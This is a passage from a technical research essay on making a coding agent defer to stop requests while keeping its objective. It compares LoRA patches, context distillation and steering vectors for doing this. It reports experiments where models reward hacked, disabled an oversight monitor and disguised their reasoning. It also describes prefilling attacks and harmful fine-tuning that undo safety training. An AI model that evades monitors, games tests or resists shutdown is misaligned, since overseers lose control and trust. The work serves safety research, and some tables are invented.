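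*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) is a counterexample. Training on clinical guidelines with LoRA lowered scores outside the subject by 6.0 points on average, and full fine-tuning did better both on those tasks and on the guidelines. LoRA trailed full fine-tuning most on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. A similar loss would be a particular problem for a deference patch, since the agent might become worse at following both stop requests and ordinary requests.

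The settings seem to matter as much as the choice of method. *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports adapters that learned a new subject while keeping general abilities near their original level. But the researchers tried many settings and kept only the five runs that beat the original model on every task, including those that measured retention. All five had similar values of $\alpha\eta/r$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This value roughly measures how strongly each training step affects the model, so a patch's rank is hard to interpret without $\alpha$ and $\eta$.

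Adapters also change the structure of the weights differently from full fine-tuning. Any matrix can be broken down into pairs of input and output directions, and each pair has a strength called a singular value. Full fine-tuning mostly makes small adjustments to the strongest existing pairs. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA often adds strong new directions, called *intruder dimensions*, that resemble none of the old ones. In one model trained on maths, they reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its original strength. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered maths accuracy by only 0.1%.

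Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a formula for how strong an adapter must be before an intruder appears in a given layer. Across 18 adapters, its predictions fell within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of cases. This is only as accurate as assigning every layer its adapter's median measured threshold, although that method requires measuring the thresholds first. The formula was more useful for separating layers with intruders from layers without them, which it did fairly well (0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Full fine-tuning spreads its change so thinly that no layer reaches the threshold.

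An interpretability tool could also use intruder dimensions to detect how developers trained each model in a deep and shallow pair. To prevent this, developers should train both models with adapters of the same rank, $\alpha$ and learning rate, and check that the two models have similar numbers of intruder dimensions. Developers should also train both from the same starting model, because the share of layers with intruder dimensions in Xie and Alanwar's rank-256 adapters ranged from 0% in OLMo-2 to 91% in Mistral.

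Most research on forgetting concerns abilities learned in pre-training, but the starting model's objective comes from later fine-tuning, and the patch is another round of fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested something similar by training RoBERTa, a small text-classification model, on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the weights before training the next. The model lost earlier skills faster than with full fine-tuning, especially at the lowest ranks. Each round had added new intruder dimensions. They suggest keeping the adapters for different tasks separate, but that wouldn't help here, because the patched agent needs its objective and its patch at the same time.

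*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. In BERT, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But the LoRA models finished with lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%, apparently because they had learned less to begin with. Because the evidence is divided, developers can't be sure that using an adapter will preserve an earlier objective.

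### Turning the patch down

Developers can weaken an adapter without retraining it. They multiply its contribution by a number $q$ between 0 and 1:

$$W'(q) = W + q\,\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The factor $q$ has to multiply the product $BA$, because multiplying both $A$ and $B$ by $q$ would scale the adapter's contribution by $q^2$. Setting $q=0$ restores the starting model regardless of what the patch did, but intermediate values may help show whether deference and the objective changed together.

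At each setting, developers would measure how often the agent stops when asked and how often its ordinary choices favour finishing. These invented figures show two possible results:

| $q$ | Stops when asked | Favours finishing, if the patch left the objective alone | Favours finishing, if the patch replaced the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 48% | 79% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 80% | 57% |
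| 0.75 | 93% | 79% | 43% |
| 1 | 98% | 78% | 30% |

The row for $q=1$ still determines whether the full-strength patch passes. The other rows show whether a weaker version might be better. If the preference for finishing held steady up to $q=0.75$ and then collapsed, developers could retest the patch on new scenarios at $q=0.75$, where the agent already stops 93% of the time, and then use it at that strength. If the preference fell steadily from the start, as in the last column, weakening the patch would recover the objective but give up deference. If the preference dipped at intermediate strengths and recovered by $q=1$, that would be suspicious too, because the agent might have come to favour finishing again for a different reason.

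When a model strongly prefers one option, percentages can hide a large change in that preference. Suppose the log-probability gap in favour of finishing falls from 6 to 3 as $q$ rises from 0 to 1. Although the gap halves, the chance of choosing to finish falls only from 99.8% to 95.3%, which might pass a test that allows a 5-point change. When the choice is between two tokens, developers should plot the gap as well as the percentage.

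Nobody appears to have published a test that scales an adapter to see whether an objective survived, so this remains a proposal. Researchers do scale adapters for other purposes, much as they merge fine-tuned models with the originals to limit damage. *Reasoning-Oriented Post-Training and Inference-Time LoRA Rescaling for Audio-Dependent Question Answering* (2026) describes scaling an adapter in a system that answers questions about recordings. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) tried trained adapters at the same five strengths as in the table and chose, for each one, the highest strength that appeared to keep regressions within a 10% limit. Of 24 adapters, 17 stayed at full strength, six went down to 0.75 and one to 0.5. But choosing a strength for each adapter worked little or no better than using 0.75 for all of them.

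*LARA* (2026) scaled a different kind of adapter, which acts on the residual stream. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, moved steadily from its original value to its trained value. The paper doesn't claim that the intermediate settings produce useful behaviour, and a patched agent might behave oddly at $q=0.5$ even if it behaves normally at both ends of the scale. Developers should check at every setting that the agent can still program and doesn't stop at random. As a control, they should run the same sweep on an adapter trained to make the agent favour short code.

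Raising $q$ above 1 may make a small drift in the objective easier to see, but it can also break the model. One of Xie and Alanwar's Llama adapters had a perplexity of 7.2 at normal strength, 13.7 at double strength and 15,562 at four times normal strength, where the model had plainly stopped working. The perplexity of a Qwen adapter rose only from 6.7 to 7.8 over the same range. Results at higher strengths can suggest which scenarios to examine more closely, but developers should judge preservation at the strength they intend to use.

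If the patch is a single rank-1 adapter in one matrix, developers can also check when it acts by recording $a \cdot x$ at every token while the patched agent works. If $a \cdot x$ is exactly zero throughout a transcript, the starting model would have given every next token the same probability. In practice the values will rarely be exactly zero, but they should be small during ordinary work and jump after a stop request. If some are large during ordinary work, developers will know which choices to test. They should look at the whole transcript, because attention can carry a change made at one token to later tokens where $a \cdot x$ is zero.

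## Distilling a system prompt into the weights

The simplest way to make the coding agent defer is to write "stop when asked" in its system prompt. This leaves the weights, and whatever training put there, unchanged. But the agent may go back to ignoring stop requests as soon as someone deletes the line, and an interpretability tool could appear to work just by finding the instruction in the text. *Context distillation* trains the agent to behave without the prompt as it did when the prompt was there. The *teacher* is the agent with the prompt, and the *student* starts with the same weights but never sees the prompt.

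Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used the method to free up room for the user's text. Their prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, about 4,600 words in all. Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would have had a different effect. A model given the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on that list doesn't predict 64 straight away, although it picks up the pattern if someone continues the list. Similarly, fine-tuning the agent on the sentence "stop when asked" would mostly make it more likely to write that sentence.

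### The loss, worked for one token

Context distillation minimises

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X|C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting model, $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is some text and $p_\theta$ is the student. The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's, and it is zero when they match. For a single next token $x$, it is

$$\sum_x p_0(x|C)\,\ln\frac{p_0(x|C)}{p_\theta(x)}$$

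Suppose someone has just asked the agent to stop, and only three tokens can come next. With invented probabilities, the sum looks like this:

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stopping" | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.20) = 1.35 |
| "Continuing" | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.70) = −0.13 |
| "Checking" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10) = −0.03 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

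Training changes the student's score for each token in proportion to the gap between the two columns, so it raises the score for "Stopping" by 0.70 for every 0.65 it lowers the score for "Continuing". When the student's probabilities reach 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08, the loss has fallen to about 0.04.

Suppose the agent is doing an ordinary job and nobody has asked it to stop. If the prompt makes no difference there, teacher and student start with the same probabilities and the loss is zero. If learning to stop starts to shift the student's ordinary choices, the loss rises and training pushes them back. Including ordinary work in the training data therefore partly protects the old objective.

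However, the loss trains the student to match the teacher, and the prompt may have changed what the teacher does. If "stop when asked" makes the prompted agent slightly more willing to settle for quick fixes, a perfect distillation will copy that too. Developers should run the ordinary choice scenarios on the prompted agent before they train anything. This takes little compute, and if the prompt alone shifts the agent's choices too far, they can reword it and try again.

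### Whose text to train on

The formula doesn't specify where the text $X$ comes from. Askell and colleagues took it from a large general corpus and had both models predict it. Such a corpus contains few requests to stop a coding agent, so a deference patch needs transcripts of an agent at work.

Developers can run the prompted teacher, delete the prompt from the transcripts and train the student to produce what the teacher wrote. On average this lowers the same divergence, though a single sampled token gives the student less information than the teacher's full set of probabilities. Because the teacher nearly always stops when asked, a student that mistakenly continues after a stop request is in a situation its training data barely covers. The teacher may also write "my instructions say to stop when asked", which would teach the student to cite instructions it doesn't have.

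Alternatively, developers can train on the student's own samples. The student works without the prompt, and the teacher processes the same transcript with the prompt added at the start, giving probabilities for each next token. When the student ignores a request to stop and runs three more commands, it can learn from the teacher's predictions how to stop at that point. Early in training, the student's samples also reflect the starting model's behaviour on ordinary jobs, which developers want to keep.

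Training on the student's samples usually means swapping the two distributions in the divergence. In the example above, the total becomes 1.62: "Continuing" adds 1.85, and the other two tokens together subtract about 0.23. The original version mainly penalises the student for rarely doing what the teacher often does. After the swap, the penalty falls mainly on things the student does often and the teacher rarely does, such as carrying on after a stop request, which is the mistake that matters most here.

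### Telling the agent what to do, or what to value

The prompt's wording affects which kind of deference the student learns. An agent could follow the instruction "Stop when asked" and still prefer the slow, reliable method on every job that nobody interrupts. "You value being corrected" describes a goal rather than a behaviour, and an agent that took it seriously would choose differently well before any stop request. It might pick a plan with more check-ins, or ask for a review it didn't need. If distillation made those choices consistent across situations, being corrected would have become part of the student's objective, and its deference would be deep rather than a surface patch.

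Developers could therefore use the same method to make both models. They could distil a behaviour prompt into one copy of the starting model and a goal prompt into another, with the same jobs, training settings and amount of text. This would make it harder for an interpretability tool to distinguish the models by detecting how they were made.

The wording of a prompt doesn't settle what a model learns from it, though. A model given the goal prompt might only talk about valuing correction. And a prompt about behaviour can affect much more than it mentions. The prompt that Askell and colleagues wrote contained no example of the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet models that read it often avoided harmful behaviour, which they attributed to the personality the prompt conveyed. "Stop when asked" might likewise suggest a timid agent, which would also give up early on difficult migrations.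 So developers have to label each student by what it chooses, not by the wording of its prompt.

### A prompt that stopped models disabling their monitor

Hudson tested a prompt that rewrites the goal. Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo each attempted 64 coding problems where code that met the specification would fail at least one test. A model could pass all the tests only by reward hacking, for example by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. Another model monitored their reasoning, and the prompt warned that their code wouldn't run if the monitor detected an intention to cheat.

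In one version of the prompt, the models' goal was to pass the tests without getting caught, and they could turn off the monitor with one line in a settings file. The rewritten version puts the corrigibility transformation into plain words. The models could still turn off the monitor, but their goal was to "act as though you will disable the monitor" without disabling it.

| Average over three models | Original goal | Rewritten goal |
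|---|---|---|
| Disabled the monitor | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Disguised their reasoning, as judged by the monitor | 17.3% | 0.1% |
| Reward hacked | 87.0% | 92.2% |

With the original goal, GLM disabled the monitor every time, while GPT-OSS, which often refused, disabled it 32.8% of the time. Kimi produced nearly all the disguised reasoning.

At first sight this is just what a surface patch should do. The models stopped resisting oversight and went on reward hacking, so their original aim seems to have survived. But every version of the prompt also ordered them to reward hack and told them not to attempt the specification. A model with no aim beyond following instructions would have cheated just as often. The 92.2% shows that the rewritten goal didn't interfere with that order, and it is very weak evidence about any aim the models had of their own. (The small rise from 87.0% came mostly from GPT-OSS.)

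The fall in resistance is also hard to interpret. The rewritten goal explicitly instructs the models not to disable the monitor, so obedience alone could explain the 1.0%. It also drops the phrase about not getting caught, which had given the models an incentive to disguise their reasoning.

A more informative experiment would start with a model whose objective is in its weights. Developers would remove the order to cheat and both goal statements from the prompt, and add only a line telling the agent to leave the monitor alone. If the agent still cheated whenever cheating was the only way to finish, the prompt would have left its objective intact, and developers could then distil the prompt. Hudson changed no weights and leaves to later work the question of whether training makes the effect more robust. Distilling the rewritten goal would be a strange way to build a surface patch, since that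 goal is meant to make deference part of what the agent pursues.

### What 96 students learned

Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 student models by distillation to study how training methods affect interpretability. The models had about a billion parameters and learned harmless behaviours: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. For 84 of the students, the teacher had been trained to show the behaviour. For the other 12, the teacher was prompted to show it, so these students are the closest match to this recipe.

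It was hard to confine the prompted behaviours to relevant requests. One version of the cake prompt forbade the model to mention ovens or draw an analogy to baking unless the user had asked about cakes. Even after repeated rewriting of the prompts, the six prompted models showed their behaviour on between 1.5% and 12.5% of unrelated requests. The distilled students showed it on 0.24% of such requests on average and 3.2% at most.

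Distillation may have contributed little to that improvement, because Szablewski and colleagues only accepted versions of each student that leaked on fewer than 1.5% of a separate set of unrelated requests. The 12 students of prompted teachers also leaked more than the rest, averaging about 0.8%. The six trained only on their teacher's answers to relevant requests averaged 0.4%, while the six also trained on its answers to general requests averaged 1.1%. The sample is small, but this pattern is what one would expect if the students were copying their teachers' stray remarks about submarines.

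For the coding agent, developers can use the prompt only when generating responses to stop requests, and generate the ordinary work from the starting model without it. The target in the loss is then $p_0(X|C)$ after a stop request and $p_0(X)$ everywhere else. If the prompt makes the agent more timid on ordinary jobs, the training data for those jobs won't include that timidity.

The students of trained teachers were much harder for interpretability tools to read. An automated investigator using an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, identified the right behaviour 16.3% of the time for these students, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models are easier to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style, whereas students learn from answers in their teacher's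 ordinary style.

But the 12 students of prompted teachers stayed highly readable. This may be because some leaked more, or because the investigator could guess some of their behaviours from their answers alone. In any case, developers who distil a prompt can't assume their patch will be hard to find.

Szablewski and colleagues also used different base models for the teachers and students, one from the OLMo family and the other from Gemma, to avoid *subliminal learning*. This is when a student picks up traits of its teacher from data that doesn't visibly contain them. The recipe described here starts the teacher and student from the same weights, so it lacks that protection. Subliminal learning might not harm the objective, because the student already has it. But if the prompt has made the teacher more passive, the student could become more passive too, even if someone has checked every transcript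 for passivity.

### Does a distilled prompt stay superficial?

Unlike a prompt, distillation changes the weights, so it may also change the old objective. The teacher can attend to the words "stop when asked" every time it predicts a token. The student must match the teacher's predictions without those words in its context, and the loss doesn't specify how. It might learn a narrow response to stop requests, or its drive to finish might weaken until almost any request outweighs it. The training data needs plenty of ordinary jobs that force a close choice, because they penalise the second solution.

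Askell and colleagues found that distilled models behaved much like prompted ones. In their larger models, prompting and distillation reduced toxic language by about the same amount. People who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost something. These comparisons cover only outputs, so they can't show whether the distilled model reaches its answers the way the prompted one does.

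A model may well hold a distilled rule more firmly than the same rule in a prompt. Slocum and colleagues found that models often gave up a false fact from a prompt when challenged, but mostly kept one they had learned by training on documents. If distillation works similarly, a user who can talk the prompted agent out of stopping might fail with the distilled one.

### When a behaviour rests on the first few words

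An agent's response to stop requests could also be superficial by depending on how its reply begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found this in the refusals of Llama 2 and an early Gemma model. When asked for something harmful, Llama's chat version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then made the base version of Llama, which had no safety training, begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". That opening alone reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%.

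"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" measured the KL divergence between safety-trained and base models at each token of a harmful answer. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later. So when the researchers supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models often continued it, and the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as more words were supplied. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and it also changed the model most at the first few tokens.

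Qi and colleagues then trained a model on answers that start out harmful and turn into a refusal, which often made it more robust against such attacks. They also reduced the damage from harmful fine-tuning by limiting how far the fine-tuning could shift the opening tokens. The models they studied are several generations old, and the results are best read as showing a shortcut that training can take.

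Distilling "stop when asked" can lead to the same shortcut. In the worked example, the loss at the first token was 1.19. Once the reply has begun "Stopping now", even the unpatched agent will probably stop, so the loss at later tokens is close to zero and the student learns little from them. The trained agent might then stop only if its reply starts the right way. Developers can check for this by starting its reply with "Let me just finish this test" and seeing whether it carries on. If it does, they can train on transcripts in which the agent begins to continue, then stops. The student's own samples would supply many of these early in training.

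A patch of this kind would change very little about the agent, but it might still fail to preserve the objective, because an agent's first few words can decide which method it uses for the next hour. If training shifts the opening of its ordinary replies from "I'll run the full test suite" to "I'll try a quick fix", changing those few tokens could reverse what its choices favour.

### Comparing the student with its teacher

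With this recipe, developers can run the ordinary choice scenarios on the prompted teacher as well as on the starting model and the student. Suppose the starting model favours finishing in 80% of them. If the teacher scores 79% and the student 68%, distillation caused the drop, and developers should add more ordinary work to the training data. If the teacher and the student both score 68%, the prompt caused it, and more training data from the same teacher won't help.

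They can do the same for stop requests. If the teacher stops 98% of the time and the student only 85%, they can quickly learn more by giving the student the prompt again. A rise to 98% would suggest that the student can still follow the instruction but hasn't fully absorbed it. If the rate stays at 85%, training may have damaged the student's ability to follow instructions in general.

Developers could also test the student with a contrary prompt, such as "finish every job, whatever anyone asks along the way". If a weak instruction like this makes the student ignore stop requests again, its deference is fragile, and the old drive to finish may be taking over. The instruction should come from someone with no authority over shutdown, for example in a comment in a file the agent reads, because an agent that truly defers to its operator might keep working if the operator's system prompt told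 it to. The control that favours short code should read the same comment, in case both agents are simply easily led.

Finally, developers should test the student in long sessions. The teacher's prompt sits at the start of the text, and its influence may fade as commands and test results accumulate. If it does, a student trained on the teacher's behaviour late in a session would learn to ignore stop requests in long jobs. A student trained only on short transcripts might also fail in long jobs, because it has never seen a stop request after 50,000 tokens of terminal output. Szablewski and colleagues trained their students on at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so their results don't show how students behave in sessions of that length.

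ShutdownMod already places its requests at ten points in each session. Developers could extend the sessions and run the teacher and student side by side, and they should put ordinary choices at the same points. If the student favours quick fixes early in a session and reliable methods later, the prompt's side effects are probably wearing off as the text gets longer. A test that used only short sessions would then have underestimated how much of the objective was left.

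## Adding a steering vector

Developers can also patch the coding agent without training it. They run the starting model on examples of deferring and resisting, compute the average difference in its activations between the two, and add that difference, called a *steering vector*, to the residual stream whenever the agent runs. Researchers also use steering vectors to bring out traits that training has put into a model, but here the vector itself supplies the deference.

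### Averaging paired answers

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, set out the usual method. Each example is a question with two possible answers, A and B. For deference, one answer accepts a change to the model and the other rejects it. The researchers run the model on the question twice, once with each letter filled in, and record the residual stream at that letter in one layer. They then average over all the questions and subtract:

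$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{defer}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{resist}})$$

The two copies of a question differ only in the final letter, so most of the information about its wording in the activations cancels out. When the model runs, the researchers replace $h$ at the chosen layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. (Earlier formulas used $v$ for a different vector.) A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model towards resisting.

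Suppose the activations held just two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for accepting answers and (1, 2) for rejecting ones. Then $v$ is (2, −1), and at $\alpha = 1$ the patch raises the first number by 2 and lowers the second by 1. So the patch strengthens whatever was more active when the model deferred and weakens whatever was more active when it resisted.

### Storing the vector in the weights

If a separate program adds the vector, one could argue that the model itself hasn't changed. Developers can get round this by storing the vector as a *bias*, a fixed vector that part of a layer adds to its output. In the notation used for late layers, giving the MLP a new bias of $\alpha v$ changes the layer's output to

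$$X^l + A^l + (M^l + \alpha v) = (X^l + A^l + M^l) + \alpha v$$

The right-hand side is the old output with the steering vector added at every token position. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) compares the same two expressions and notes that where the vector is added matters when the vector depends on the input. In some models, such as Gemma 2, the MLP's output is rescaled before it is added to the residual stream, so the bias has to be added after the rescaling. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) notes that training a bias inside a layer differs from training a steering vector, because the two receive different gradients. This doesn't affect developers who compute $v$ by averaging and store it.

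Panickssery and colleagues added their vectors only at positions after the user's prompt, whereas a bias also changes how the model processes the prompt. Developers who store such a vector as a bias therefore need to measure its effect again.

### The same push at every token

As with frozen layers, everything before the addition stays the same as long as the starting and patched models read the same text. At the layer where developers add the vector, a linear probe with weights $w$ gives

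$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

Adding the vector shifts every score by the same amount, so the probe still ranks the outcomes in the same order. The ranking would stay the same even if the vector's effect on the later layers reversed all the agent's choices.

The weakness of this recipe is that it adds the same vector whether the agent is debugging or being asked to stop. A low-rank adapter can learn to do almost nothing during ordinary work, but a steering vector is a constant bias, so only the later layers can make its effect depend on the situation.

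In an invented example, the log-probability gap between stopping and continuing is −2 after a stop request, and the vector raises it by 5, so the agent stops. During ordinary work the gap is −12, and the vector raises it to −7. The chance of stopping is then only 0.09% at each decision, but over 200 decisions the agent has about a 17% chance of stopping unprompted, compared with 0.1% without the vector.

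Constant vectors can also change far more than one habit. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all of Llama 3.1 8B's weights and used reinforcement learning to train one added vector per layer. The model's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 1.1% to 70.4%, compared with 76.5% after full fine-tuning. Some of the gain may have come from learning to present answers in the required format. Sinii and colleagues take their results as evidence that the vectors amplify abilities the model already had. A single averaged vector should have less effect than trained vectors in every layer, but developers can't assume a patch is harmless just because it only adds a constant.

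A constant vector is also easy to detect, because anyone who can compare the patched model's activations with the starting model's on the same text will find the same difference at every token in that layer. Developers could add a vector of equal length to the deep model, chosen to have little effect on its behaviour, so that this difference doesn't reveal which model is shallow.

### The corrigibility questions

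Most evidence on steering deference comes from one set of questions, which Panickssery and colleagues took from the questionnaires by Perez and colleagues. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) report in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that the set has 290 pairs for making the vector and 50 for testing it. Each question asks whether the model consents to a change in how it behaves, such as speaking more slang.

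Panickssery and colleagues added the resulting vector to Llama 2 13B and measured the average probability the model gave to the accepting answer. They also tried system prompts that encouraged or discouraged corrigibility.

| System prompt | $\alpha = -1$ | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| For corrigibility | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Against corrigibility | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

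The vector clearly works on these 50 questions, even though such a small sample leaves an uncertainty of up to about 10 points either way. But it had much less effect when the prompt told the model to resist, and a starting model has an objective that makes it resist.

GPT-4 rated the 7-billion-parameter model's free-text answers for corrigibility on a ten-point scale. The vector raised the unmodified model's average from 2.82 to 4.70. In a model first fine-tuned on the rejecting answers, the vector raised the average only from 1.60 to 2.92, about the same as the unmodified model's average without the vector. Fine-tuning on the accepting answers, with no vector, gave an average of 6.49.

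Consenting to a change of tone is also only a small part of deference. Mayne and colleagues warn that the vector may contain features related to computing and language models, because every question is about altering an AI system, but they did not measure this. A coding agent constantly reads about computing, so such a component might affect its ordinary work more than a chatbot's.

Another question is about the model becoming less helpful to users who don't pay, and the objection in the rejecting answer is that this is unhelpful. Subtracting the activations for answers like that could weaken the model's tendency to be helpful. An agent that favours finishing useful work might lose part of its objective this way, although one example doesn't show how common such answers are.

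A steering vector's effect can also depend on which answer is labelled A and which B. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised which letter went with which answer and still found that the corrigibility vector had more effect when the accepting answer was B. Balancing the letters in the training questions therefore isn't enough to remove this bias, and developers should report results for the two letters separately.

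They could also make pairs that look more like the agent's work. For example, they could take a transcript that ends in a stop request and compare activations when the agent's reply begins by stopping with those when it begins by continuing. Similar pairs about pausing a download or cancelling a print job would show how much of the vector represents stopping things in general.

### How often the vector works

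A steering vector's average effect can hide many inputs on which it does the opposite of what researchers wanted. Tan and colleagues describe large differences among their 40 sets of questions, with nearly half the inputs going the wrong way in several of them, although *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) credits them with a figure of 30–50% of inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that about a third of inputs overall went the wrong way in Llama 2 7B, ranging from 3% to 50% across 36 sets.

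Corrigibility is among the easier behaviours to steer. Tan and colleagues name it as a set with a large typical effect, though the effect still varied widely from one question to the next. Its share of wrong-way inputs is therefore probably towards the bottom of the range. Even 5% would matter for a patch, because those could be the stop requests that the starting model already resists most. (A push in the wrong direction changes the odds and doesn't always change the answer.)

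Tan and colleagues also inserted instructions for or against the target behaviour into the prompts. Sets that were easy to steer usually stayed easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama 2 7B and 0.69 in a 14B Qwen model. Vectors tended to transfer less well when the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings, though the relationship was weak. This is a reason to make the vector from the starting model, in situations where that model resists.

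More questions of the same kind may not help much. Braun and colleagues found that with 200 to 500 examples, drawing a fresh sample gave nearly the same vector (a cosine similarity above 0.99), so 290 pairs should be enough to determine the direction. But when they presented the same examples in different formats, the vectors had similarities as low as 0.07 and still steered about equally well, so there is probably no single "deference direction".

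The effect also depends on the layer. Panickssery and colleagues got the largest effects at layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter model and layer 14 or 15 of the larger one. Azizi and colleagues report that the vector had the wrong sign at most layers on three of four tasks (sycophancy, toxicity and refusing harmful requests). They did not test corrigibility, and they made each vector from only 20 pairs. Their measure is also hard to interpret because they count an input as steered the wrong way if an undesired first token remains likelier than the desired one, even if it was already likelier without the vector. Random vectors "failed" on 60–86% of inputs in most conditions, where one would expect about half if the measure counted only changes.

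Their free-text results are more worrying. They added a vector meant to strengthen refusal, and the share of harmful requests that Qwen refused fell from 78% to 36–44%, depending on the layer. In Llama it fell from 62% to 24–52%. They then removed the part of the vector that lay along a few "sharp" directions, in which a tiny change has a large and erratic effect on the output. Refusal rates rose to 88–98% in Qwen and 74–76% in Llama. The removed part made up only 1–5% of the vector's squared length.

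Stronger steering can also make a model incoherent. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at a range of strengths. As the strength increased, the target behaviour usually became more pronounced and then faded. Averaged over all trials, a judge model rated steered answers 49 out of 100 for coherence and 44 for relevance, compared with about 88 and about 80 for prompted answers. An incoherent agent might stop when asked only because it had lost track of its task.

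None of these studies added a corrigibility vector to an agent while it was working on a task. A multiple-choice answer takes one token, but an agent may write thousands and then act on them. In one model that Azizi and colleagues tested, the gap between steered and unsteered next-token predictions grew 3.8-fold over 100 tokens. A vector that works well on "Do you consent?" may therefore have quite a different effect midway through a long session. Only a test such as ShutdownMod would show whether the agent stops.

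### Does the objective survive?

There is a reasonable argument that adding a constant steering vector should leave a model's ranking of two options unchanged, because the vector treats both alike. If later layers score a reliable method at 5 and a quick fix at 3, and the vector lowers each score by 4, the scores become 1 and −1, and the reliable method still leads by 2. Gilg and colleagues did change a model's choice between two tasks, but they added a vector to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's.

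However, later layers rescale the activations to a standard length before using them, so a large added vector shrinks everything else. If the vector is as long as the original activation and at right angles to it, the lead of 2 shrinks to about 1.4. If we treat the lead as a difference in log-probability, the agent would choose the reliable method 80% of the time instead of 88%. The MLPs can also act like switches, and the constant added vector might turn one off.

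The way researchers make the vector is another reason for concern. Mayne and colleagues examined the corrigibility vector in Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features. Of the features active on accepting or rejecting answers, 51.2% were more active on the rejecting ones. Adding the vector should suppress those features. Some may represent only the word "No", but others might represent the preferences behind the refusal.

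Steering can affect traits close to a model's objective. Bas and Novak found that power-seeking was among the behaviours where steering outperformed prompting by the most. Across their group of misaligned behaviours, which included deception, steering averaged 71.3 out of 100 and prompting 69.4. If adding one vector makes a model seek power, a deference vector that points partly in the opposite direction might reduce power-seeking. If the starting model's objective includes keeping control of its work, that objective would then be less well preserved.

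*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) offers the most direct evidence that such a direction can carry a broad disposition. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Since the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated subject areas, including code, and the main directions of difference overlapped 657 times more than random ones would.

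He then fine-tuned the model on narrowly bad data while removing those directions from its activations throughout training. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. A random vector of the same length had no such effect.

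If training had implanted the finishing objective partly by strengthening a reckless persona, a deference vector could push the agent back towards caution. The agent would then stop when asked, but it would also make different choices on ordinary jobs. This is an inference, and a preference for finishing may not depend on any persona. Nadaf studied one model, and removing the directions also prevented it from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. When he edited the weights *after* fine-tuning in three different ways, the misaligned disposition remained, so a change made after training may leave more of the objective in place than the training results suggest.

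### Effects on refusing harmful requests

A deference vector might also make the agent more willing to help with harmful requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards traits with no obvious connection to refusal, then gave them harmful requests, with and without simple tricks for getting round safety training. Depending on the trait and model, the share of requests that succeeded rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Without the tricks, it usually changed by less than 15 points.

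Li and colleagues compared each vector with a refusal direction, the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests. In five of the six models, the cosine similarity between the two explained at least 85% of the variation in how much a vector changed the success of one type of attack. In the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, it explained almost none. Removing each vector's component along the refusal direction consistently reduced the vector's effect, which suggests that the overlap contributed to it.

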